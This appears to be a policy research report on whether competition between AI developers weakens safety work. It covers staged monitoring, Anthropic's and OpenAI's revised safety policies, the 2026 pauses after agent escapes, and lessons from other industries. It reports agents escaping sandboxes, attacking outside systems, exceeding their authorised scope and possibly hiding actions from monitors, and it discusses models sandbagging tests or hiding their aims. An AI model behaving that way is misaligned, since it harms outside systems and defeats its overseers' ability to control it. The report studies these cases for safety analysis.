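OpenAI monitors its most capable models in stages. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. For the most serious alerts, its staff should pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

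If 30% of a developer's computing power went to work that needed such monitoring, the monitoring would take another 6%. That is close to the 5% set aside for safety research in Gan's model. However, monitoring mainly catches misconduct by the current AI model, while safety research also protects later ones.

The 20% is OpenAI's own estimate, and the true cost varies a lot between types of work. Before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. It has therefore probably increased its spending on monitoring, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much because it gives no earlier figure.

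An early version of Anthropic's safety policy also set a percentage, calling for testers to use 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a more general requirement to match the effort that attackers would probably make, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The new standard could require more work, but it would be harder for outsiders to check.

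Safety staffing is also hard to track. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. The team assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. Even if OpenAI did disband the team, that would not prove it had cut its safety work, because the same people could continue it in other teams.

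Better figures on safety spending would still be hard to interpret, because a developer that doubles its spending may have become more careful, or its models may have become harder to make safe. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer can quadruple the computing power it uses for safety and still become more likely to cause a disaster.

### Whether competition has shortened testing

The clearest sign of competitive pressure would be a developer cutting its tests short to match a rival's release. The insurance article cited earlier refers to accounts of leading firms rushing tests for dangerous capabilities. The companies' own documents contain less dramatic examples.

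In an account of its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days past a three-month deadline. Some tests also left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. This can make a model look less dangerous than it is, although Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

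Anthropic then extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had forced staff to test often rather than thoroughly. Testing less often can therefore mean testing better, but it also gives a model more time to improve between assessments, and that improvement can be much larger when progress is fast.

OpenAI runs quick automated tests on every model that its safety rules cover. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group can also ask for slower checks, such as attempts by human experts or laboratory studies. The April 2025 revision relied more on automated tests, partly to speed up product development. If a model deliberately performs badly, the framework requires testers to overcome this or assume that the model is more capable than it appears.

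These documents show that both companies had to balance speed against thoroughness, but not whether either would have tested longer with fewer rivals.

### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). This commitment did not depend on what other developers did. In February 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced it with weaker commitments, some of which apply only if competitors are far behind or have strong safeguards of their own.

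Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's change to its policy is unusually clear evidence that expected competition can weaken a safety commitment, because the company gives competition as the reason. It is weaker evidence about safety investment, since Anthropic might have changed the commitment without cutting any safeguard. Earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

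Another justification for the change has less to do with rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out and required more subjective judgement than it liked. A monopolist would face the same conflict of interest when applying its own rules, though a developer with competitors has more to lose from a pause.

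The current policy contains three commitments that refer to competitors. The last row of the table describes a case that none of them covers.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
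| All competitors that have such a model, or soon will, have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor has such a model, or soon will, with weak safeguards | No commitment to delay |

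Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research appears to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The table of commitments does not give a number for a "significant" lead, so Anthropic has to judge when it has lost one.

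Both commitments to delay are less likely to apply when there are more competitors. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two developers to five halves the leader's average lead. The condition on competitors' safeguards also becomes harder to meet. If each competitor independently had a 70% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all of them did would be 70% with one competitor and 24% with four. Anthropic's policy is therefore stricter on paper when the industry has fewer developers. This reflects Anthropic's beliefs about competition but isn't evidence that they are correct.

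Anthropic can still pause when none of these commitments applies, and says it would strongly consider doing so. But rivals cannot rely on an optional pause, so a firm commitment would do more to help developers slow down together.

Anthropic's rewritten policy also added some checks. The company now publishes redacted reports on the risks from its models and gives the full versions to at least 200 employees. About once a year, it will pay an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether those procedures made its models safe.

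### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI's safety framework allows it to reduce the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, then announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

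OpenAI announced the clause in April 2025 and presented it as a response to changes at the frontier. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks.

The reasoning behind the clause is fairly strong when the danger comes from people misusing AI. If a rival's model will help anyone who wants to carry out an attack, OpenAI's safeguards may not prevent any attacks, because attackers can use the rival's model instead.

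The reasoning is much weaker for misaligned systems. A rival's escaped system does not make an escape from OpenAI any less harmful. If each company's system has an independent 10% chance of escaping, there is a 19% chance that at least one does. If OpenAI cut its own risk to 2%, the combined chance would fall to about 12%, even if its rival's risk stayed at 10%. Because the clause requires that overall risk not rise, it should be hard to use to justify relaxing safeguards against misalignment.

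OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer gives less assurance, because a very careless rival sets a very low minimum. If each rival's safeguards had a random score between 0 and 100, the weakest would score 50 on average with one rival, but only 20 with four. Adding developers could therefore lower the standard OpenAI has to beat, even if developers were no less careful on average.

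Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without a formal adjustment. When OpenAI's advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the existing risk from other companies' models. A dangerous release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's next release look acceptable.

In May 2026, OpenAI said the framework was still the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. The framework says that OpenAI expects to update it before any model reaches the Critical level, which requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model at that level, because of its ability to find and exploit security flaws. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 revision, so the expected update had apparently not appeared.

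### Weaker triggers for autonomous behaviour

Before the accidents of 2026, both companies had also changed their rules on autonomous systems. Anthropic's earlier policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads to further tests and faster preparation of the stronger safeguards but does not automatically require them. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not justify those safeguards.

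OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had treated several kinds of autonomy as one category of serious risk, but now split them up. It kept formal capability thresholds for AI that improves itself and moved long autonomous tasks and self-copying to a group for further research, saying it did not yet understand well enough how these abilities would lead to severe harm. It still required a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that reached a high level of danger in another category.

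Neither company gave competition as the reason. Both changes could have been honest corrections to rules written before anyone knew which abilities mattered, and stricter thresholds might not have prevented the later accidents. But the changes gave both companies more freedom to continue while autonomous AI was becoming commercially useful.

### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems without authorisation. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

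After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its research systems from running frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each type of work before letting that work resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also did no reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

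OpenAI says these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not quantify either. The pause was partial, and OpenAI later pointed out that some work restarted quickly under new controls. The company gave safety and alignment work priority in moving to the more secure systems, so it temporarily shifted resources towards safety as well as slowing down.

OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, it used AI agents to attack its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. OpenAI said it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

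On 22 October, two outside reviewers, METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reported several new weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified the fixes.

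OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training about three weeks earlier. That delay is well below the lag of about six months that firms could tolerate in Fudenberg and Koh's model at a hazard of 11% a year. But a rival that had slowed down to match OpenAI would have stayed slow for those three weeks after the pause had ended.

In September, OpenAI shelved the public launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described holding the model back as part of a slower pace of releases.

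Other developers also paused or delayed some of their work. In August, Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns.

The training pauses were short compared with the delays in some of the race models. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. In Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched developers finished 25 days later, its chance of winning the prize would fall by about 1.4 percentage points. The actual delay may have been shorter, because some research continued, or longer, because moving work to secure systems caused further delays. The pauses show that a leading developer will accept a delay of weeks, but they provide little evidence about whether it would accept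 a delay of a year.

### What prompted developers to hold back

OpenAI said it slowed down in the summer because of the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It did not make the slowdown depend on what rivals did. The September pause followed another escape, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests.

These decisions are compatible with models in which danger affects a developer's choices, but a simple race model, in which a developer never gives up speed unless its rivals do too, does not fit them well. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leading firm slows down even if its rival keeps racing, provided the hazard it avoids is above 20% a year. An accident can also change a developer's estimate of its own risk.

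In the first section's example, a firm that estimated a 10% risk of failure left out a safeguard costing 5 because it would have saved only 3.2. If an accident convinces the firm that the risk is 30%, and the safeguard still removes four fifths of it, the saving rises to 9.6. The safeguard is then worth building, even though the number of competitors and the firm's concern for the public haven't changed.

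Customers are a less obvious cause. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran a research model that OpenAI had not released, so better containment would not have improved a product that customers were using. OpenAI also does not mention lost sales in its account of the summer pause. Still, an attack on another company could frighten business customers, particularly those that had chosen a supplier for its reliability, and a company might prefer not to admit this publicly.

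OpenAI's written rules may also have had some effect. Its framework requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level even during development. Once OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might be at that level, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, not only during training and tests. A rival's progress would not have removed that requirement automatically. But OpenAI itself decides when a model reaches the Critical level, and its leaders make the final decision about which safeguards are sufficient.

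Laws prompted some disclosure. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its safety practices matched the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The document applied parts of OpenAI's existing framework to those requirements, so it may have changed the company's reporting more than its safety practices.

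### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Pressure from American regulators may also have contributed to the August pause, but only if OpenAI already knew about an FTC inquiry or expected one. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the FTC opened an inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

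The FTC enforces both competition law and consumer protection law, which covers unfair or deceptive business practices. In an inquiry that began in 2024, it had already studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. Keith (2026) writes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the new inquiry concerns risks to consumers instead. As of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations.

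The FTC has also sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports, citing a source who spoke to Axios, that the FTC wanted documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials. The agency also planned to question the companies' top executives and send demands to other AI companies. A day earlier, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, alleging that it violated consumer protection laws.

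The request for marketing materials is relevant to the claim that customers reward safe developers, because customers can do so only if they can believe what developers tell them. If the FTC punished false safety claims, careless developers would have more to lose by pretending to be careful. But if a developer made few safety claims, the FTC would have little to challenge as false. It would then have to show that the developer's conduct was unfair to consumers, which could be difficult if the main victims were other companies or the general public.

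### Why the record cannot isolate the effect of competition

Only a few companies build frontier models, so one unusual chief executive could change the apparent effect of competition on safety. The companies also differ in many ways besides how much competition they face. If Anthropic published more about its models' risks than Meta, the reason could be its founders' beliefs, its customers or its models' abilities.

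The number of rivals has also risen along with the danger, so published safety shares alone don't show how competition affected them. The number of developers at the OECD's economic frontier rose from two to eight over three years, while the best models became much more capable. Suppose one developer's safety share rose from 4% to 6% in that period. Competition could have lowered the share by three percentage points, if more dangerous models alone would have raised it to 9%, or added one point, if they would have raised it only to 5%.

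Public events make the comparison even harder. After the attack on Hugging Face, every developer learned something about the danger at about the same time, while politicians, customers and rivals were also reacting. If several companies held back within a few months, they may have been following one another, or each may have reached the same conclusion independently.

Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves, which have good reasons to announce a pause but few to disclose that they shortened a test. Even honest incident reports can mislead. Suppose agents at each of two companies take 100 unauthorised actions. If one company detects and reports 80 of them and the other only 20, the company with better monitoring looks four times as dangerous.

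OpenAI expanded its monitoring in the same months that it reported many new incidents, so some of those reports may reflect better detection rather than worse behaviour. To separate the two, outsiders would need to know how much activity each company monitored and how many planted violations its monitors caught. To estimate the effect of competition, they would also need comparable figures on safety spending for models of similar capability, from before and after a rival caught up.

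## How competition has affected safety in other industries

To measure how competition affects safety, researchers need many similar firms with differing numbers of rivals and a record of their safety failures. Frontier AI has neither, so the evidence comes from older industries. Competition made vehicle inspectors in New York State more lenient, whereas American nuclear plants seem to have become safer after they began selling power in competitive markets. The results for hospitals, airlines and banks are mixed.

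### When customers want a lenient firm

Private garages in New York test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. They can compete by being lenient, since most drivers want a pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage. Because 93% of cars passed, this means one more rival let through about 1 in 100 of the cars that should have failed.

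Garages had a clear motive to pass cars, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and a garage earns far more from repairs than from tests. Facilities that test only their own fleets, such as a city's police cars, cannot lose customers this way, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

The effect also depended on how easy cheating was. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults just before the test, but this resets several indicators that take time to recover. The state allowed two unset indicators on cars from model year 2000 or earlier but only one on newer cars. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones.

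The first rival had about three times the average effect on pass rates, but they kept rising until roughly the sixth rival. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, but this did not stop the cheating. Bond-rating agencies are paid by the companies they rate, and Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which the entry of a third agency pushed ratings up.

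More competitors do not always lead to more misconduct. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to it if firms respond to new rivals by specialising.

### When prices are fixed and customers want quality

English hospitals also compete at fixed prices, but their patients want good care. In 2006, the National Health Service (NHS) let patients choose their hospital and began paying hospitals a regulated price for each treatment. Before then, local public agencies chose the hospitals and negotiated prices, as NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains.

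Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2013), in *Death by Market Power*, used the reform to compare hospitals with more and less scope for competition. The 2010 version of the study used data on 162 hospitals. Where there was more scope for competition, patients became less likely to die and left hospital sooner, and their treatment cost no more. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) also reports that deaths from heart attacks fell in more competitive areas after the reform.

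Heart attack patients rarely compare hospitals, so these deaths mainly indicate a hospital's general standards. The results differ for treatments planned in advance. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Gravelle, Siciliani and Moscelli, 2020) found that hospitals with more rivals reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements after the same reform, and made patients wait longer. A fixed price can have this effect if it is too low. If the NHS pays £5,000 for an operation and one more patient costs the hospital £6,000, the hospital loses £1,000 on each extra patient that a better reputation attracts.

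The evidence has other weaknesses. In *'Hospital mergers increase death and harm'?* (2019), the Health Foundation, a British health charity, points out that the studies rely on routine administrative records and have to assume, for example, that these identify heart attacks correctly. The charity also rejects the UK competition authority's claim that a later study of patient harm confirmed the benefits of competition.

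Under an earlier NHS reform, in the 1990s, hospitals competed on price for contracts from public agencies. *Competition and Quality*, by Burgess, Gossage and Propper, found that this competition appeared to go with higher death rates after heart attacks. Propper also worked on the study of the later, fixed-price reform, which found the opposite. One likely reason for the difference is that the agencies could see a lower price more easily than a lower death rate. When the price is fixed, hospitals have to attract patients in some other way.

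### When a failure stops the firm's own income

From the late 1990s, many American states opened electricity generation to competition, and regulated utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, compared the change in these reactors' safety records with the change at reactors that utilities kept. After the transfers, unplanned power changes fell by 17%, fires by 46%, serious enforcement actions by 35% and workers' total radiation exposure by 25%. These estimates are imprecise, and the data are also compatible with a small increase in unplanned power changes. In the version published in 2014, Hausman again concluded that safety improved.

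The reactors also produced more electricity, which gave them more opportunities to fail. For a given level of output, unplanned power changes fell by 28% and enforcement actions by 42%.

Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant loses money. In the figures Hausman cites, running a nuclear plant cost 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour and running a fossil-fuel steam plant cost 4.05 cents. If the fossil-fuel plant sets the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $450,000 each day it is shut down. Regulated utilities could often pass such losses on to customers, but the new owners could not.

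This incentive depends on strict inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors permanently at plants and can order an unsafe plant to shut down. In an account of the research for general readers, Hausman warns that the result might not hold under weaker regulation, because owners' liability for a catastrophe is limited. The result might also not hold at a plant that is about to close, because its owner has no future profits to protect.

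Owners of nuclear plants also have reasons to worry about one another's plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, owners in the United States realised that an accident at any plant could close them all, and founded an organisation that inspects reactors and spreads good practice. They would share the cost of a major accident too. In 2010, each could owe about $112 million per reactor for an accident anywhere in the country. For all 104 reactors, that came to about $11.6 billion, on top of $375 million in private insurance.

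Hausman's study cannot show what happens when the number of firms rises, because ownership became more concentrated as the reactors faced market prices for the first time. Before the sales, most owners had only one or two reactors. Davis and Wolfram report in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that the three largest companies came to control more than a third of nuclear capacity.

### When competition squeezes profits

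After the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, people worried that price competition would lead airlines to skimp on maintenance, which passengers cannot see. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its expected accident rate the following year was 7.4% lower. For an average airline, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

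Rose's main estimate of the link between airlines' profits and safety is statistically weak. But the effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so good management is probably not the only reason profitable airlines were safer. The link was strongest for smaller airlines. Profits had no clear effect on accidents among the largest airlines, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because regulators watched them more closely.

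Rose measured airlines' profits rather than the number of competitors, and found no increase in accident risk after deregulation. An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reports that fatal accidents fell from an average of 6.3 a year under regulation to 3.8 afterwards. But accident rates were already falling as aircraft improved, so the drop does not show that competition made flying safer. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality of their service.

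According to Brigham Young University (BYU), a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found that airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. A firm just short of its target may therefore be more tempted to save on safety than one in serious trouble.

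Researchers have long debated how banks' profits affect the risks they take. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that competition had reduced the value of a bank's charter, its licence to do business, and that banks took more risks because they had less to lose. In an earlier version of the paper, Keeley tested this with data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986.

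Suppose a bank can make a gamble that brings in $8 million half the time and bankrupts it otherwise, with insurance repaying its depositors. If the bank's future profits are worth $10 million, the gamble gains it $4 million on average but costs it an average of $5 million in lost future profits, so it declines. If competition halves those future profits, the expected cost falls to $2.5 million and the bank gambles. Deposit insurance contributes to this risk-taking because depositors no longer have to care what the bank does. A study of early insurance schemes published by the Cato Institute found that they increased risk for this reason.

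Boyd and de Nicoló's *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) called the evidence for Keeley's view "mixed" and showed that concentration can make banks riskier instead. Banks with market power charge more interest on loans, which can lead borrowers to take more risk. Suppose a company borrows 100 and can choose a safe project that returns 115 or a risky one that returns 124 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the risky project fails, the company goes bankrupt and repays nothing. At 5% interest, the safe project earns the company 10 and the risky one earns 9.5 on average. At 10%, the safe project earns 5 and the risky one 7.

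Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal (2006), in *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, suggest that earlier results conflicted partly because researchers had good measures of risk or of competition, but rarely of both. With newer data, Boyd and colleagues found no trade-off between competition and stability. *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* describes another possibility, in which competition makes banks choose safer loans, but the banks still fail more often because lower profits leave them less to absorb losses.

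### Whether AI safeguards meet the same conditions

The table compares the five industries.

| Industry | What customers want | Who sets the price | What a failure costs the firm | Safety under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle testing | A pass | State | Little, unless the state detects cheating | Worse |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Good care | Government | Patients who choose another hospital | Better for heart attacks, worse for hips and knees |
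| Nuclear power | Electricity from any plant | Wholesale market | All sales while the plant is shut | Probably better |
| Airlines | Safe flights, but maintenance is invisible | Market since 1978 | Lost bookings, dearer insurance | No worse overall, but less profitable airlines had more accidents |
| Banking | Deposits that are safe because of insurance | Mostly the market | Its charter and future profits | Disputed |

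Like airline passengers, AI customers cannot easily see whether a company has adequate safeguards. Public information can help. Gaynor and colleagues note that the 2006 hospital reform also gave patients information about quality and waiting times. Published safety tests could similarly inform AI customers, provided models behave in tests as they do elsewhere.

Few customers want a misaligned model, but many may want fewer safeguards. An AI agent takes longer if it has to ask for permission, cannot reach the internet or stops whenever a monitor raises a false alarm. The customer benefits from a faster agent, while most of the danger falls on other people, like the pollution from a car that wrongly passed its emissions test. Competition could therefore encourage developers to loosen safeguards.

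The New York study applies even more directly to the companies that audit AI developers. A developer is its auditor's customer and usually wants a favorable report. If it can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, having more auditors to choose from may weaken audits. A regulator could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors to developers, so that strict auditors would not lose business. Tests that are harder to manipulate would also help, as they did with newer cars.

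AI developers set their own prices, so customers can choose a cheaper model over a safer one, much as NHS agencies probably chose cheaper care over safer care in the 1990s. Fixing prices would not solve this, because developers would compete harder on whatever else customers noticed, which might be speed or willingness to follow any instruction. When prices were fixed, competition improved heart attack care but also encouraged garages to be lenient.

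The steep fall in AI prices is more worrying if Keeley is right, because a developer with small future profits has less to lose. The public is also like a deposit insurer that charges every bank the same premium, because it bears any damage that a developer cannot pay for but does not charge riskier developers more. Rose's results suggest paying particular attention to smaller or less profitable developers, whereas Madsen's suggest watching any developer close to a financial target.

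A nuclear plant's owner loses revenue as soon as a reactor stops, but a safety failure does not automatically stop an AI developer's income, especially if it mostly involves a model that is not on sale, as in the Hugging Face attack. A government could create a similar incentive by suspending a developer's commercial service after a serious escape, even if an unreleased model caused it. The shutdown of Fable 5 showed that the US government can cut off a commercial model, but companies would need to know in advance which failures would lead to a suspension.

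That would require an inspector with the NRC's powers. AI companies have voluntarily agreed to admit evaluators, who may find problems but cannot shut down a service. Inspectors would also need to recognise a dangerous AI system, which is harder than finding a faulty valve. The shared liability of nuclear plant owners may be easier to copy. If every frontier developer had to pay after an accident at any one of them, each would have a reason to check its rivals' safeguards.

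### Learning from accidents

The largest difference between the older industries and AI is that the older industries learned from repeated accidents, which most of their firms and customers survived. The airlines in Rose's study had about 980 accidents in 30 years, about 120 of them fatal. After each accident, investigators could look for the cause and regulators could change the rules. After a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975, the NRC rewrote its fire regulations, which made other plants safer. If an AI system permanently took control, people could not count on having a chance to improve the safeguards afterward.

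Hausman could not measure the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, because catastrophes are so rare that never having had one is little evidence that a plant is safe. Hausman therefore had to assume that plants with fewer fires and unplanned power changes are also less likely to have a catastrophe.

Researchers could make the same assumption about AI and count unauthorised actions by agents, which are now common enough to study. The assumption is reasonable for accidents caused by careless security. It is much less reliable for a misaligned system that behaves well to hide its aims, because its developer would have few incidents to count.

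## How long AI systems will need people, and how competition affects that

Airlines and nuclear plant operators could learn from accidents because people were still in charge afterwards. Whether people would still be in charge after an AI accident may depend on how long AI systems need human labour, and forecasts of this differ by decades. Competition gives companies a reason to automate the jobs that keep AI systems dependent on people.

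### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a test for whether AI systems still need people. The systems are self-sufficient if, after everybody suddenly died, they could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely, using the chips, power stations, factories and robots already in place.

To survive without people, AI systems would first have to keep running, which means repairing and eventually replacing the equipment that powers and houses their chips. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Whether they could manage without people also depends on what people have let AI do. An AI that could run a power station would still fail if people ran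 all the power stations and there were too few robots to take over.

In the same post, published in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, and he saw a 10% to 20% chance that it would never happen.

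Cotra's forecast relies on AI speeding up its own development. In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, she describes three stages in the automation of any industry. At "adequacy", AI can produce something without people, even if slowly. At "parity", removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people. At "supremacy", the industry would do better without people, as computer chess does now. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could probably learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating the production of AI would then mostly require building enough machines and putting AI in control of them.

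Lee expects the physical part to take much longer. Six years before the debate, he visited a company whose sidewalk robots delivered lunch reliably, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable humanoid robots, even after somebody builds one with all the necessary abilities.

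### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

Today's humanoid robots do little useful work. Cotra thinks the main reason is the AI that controls them, while Lee thinks their bodies are also inadequate. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can lift a fragile object without crushing it, which is much harder for a robot than dancing.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives some evidence for Cotra's view. People have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and also to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Skilled control can therefore make up for crude hands. But people also maintained all this equipment, and maintenance is Lee's other main concern.

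Suppose a robot runs for 100 hours between breakdowns, and each repair takes 20 hours of another robot's work. Repairs then use a fifth of all robot labour, which is a large share but sustainable. If each repair took more than 100 hours, the robots could not keep themselves running, however many there were at the start. Production figures alone are therefore not enough to determine how long AI systems will need people.

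The two also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if all their employees disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan each know the settings and faults of particular machines. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on those jobs because automating them is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her second answer is weaker if the AI has only a few months of spare parts to practise with.

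Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She can imagine a later stage in which millions of robots do most of the work and only thousands of people are still needed. Lee doubts that the number could fall so far, because the remaining tasks would be scattered around the world. If a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. As a hypothetical example, 50,000 such sites with one worker on each of four shifts would need 200,000 people.

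The number of people AI systems need matters because people could lose the ability to restrain these systems while the systems still need them. Millions of workers could probably refuse to cooperate in ways that nobody could easily suppress, but Cotra points out that a few thousand could be coerced or might help willingly.

Self-sufficient AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra thinks that very intelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. He compares the problem to building a bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but no engineer can build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch.

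Lee and Cotra mostly agree about what to watch. Lee would change his mind if the number of cheap, reliable humanoid robots rose quickly, even if their hands were clumsy, because people could redesign machines with larger knobs. He expects factories to prefer specialised robots and keep people for whatever those robots cannot do. Cotra would like researchers to map every step in the production of AI and track how many people each one needs.

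### How fast robots could multiply

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates robot production in 2025 and its growth rate since 2022.

| Type of robot | Produced in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
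| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

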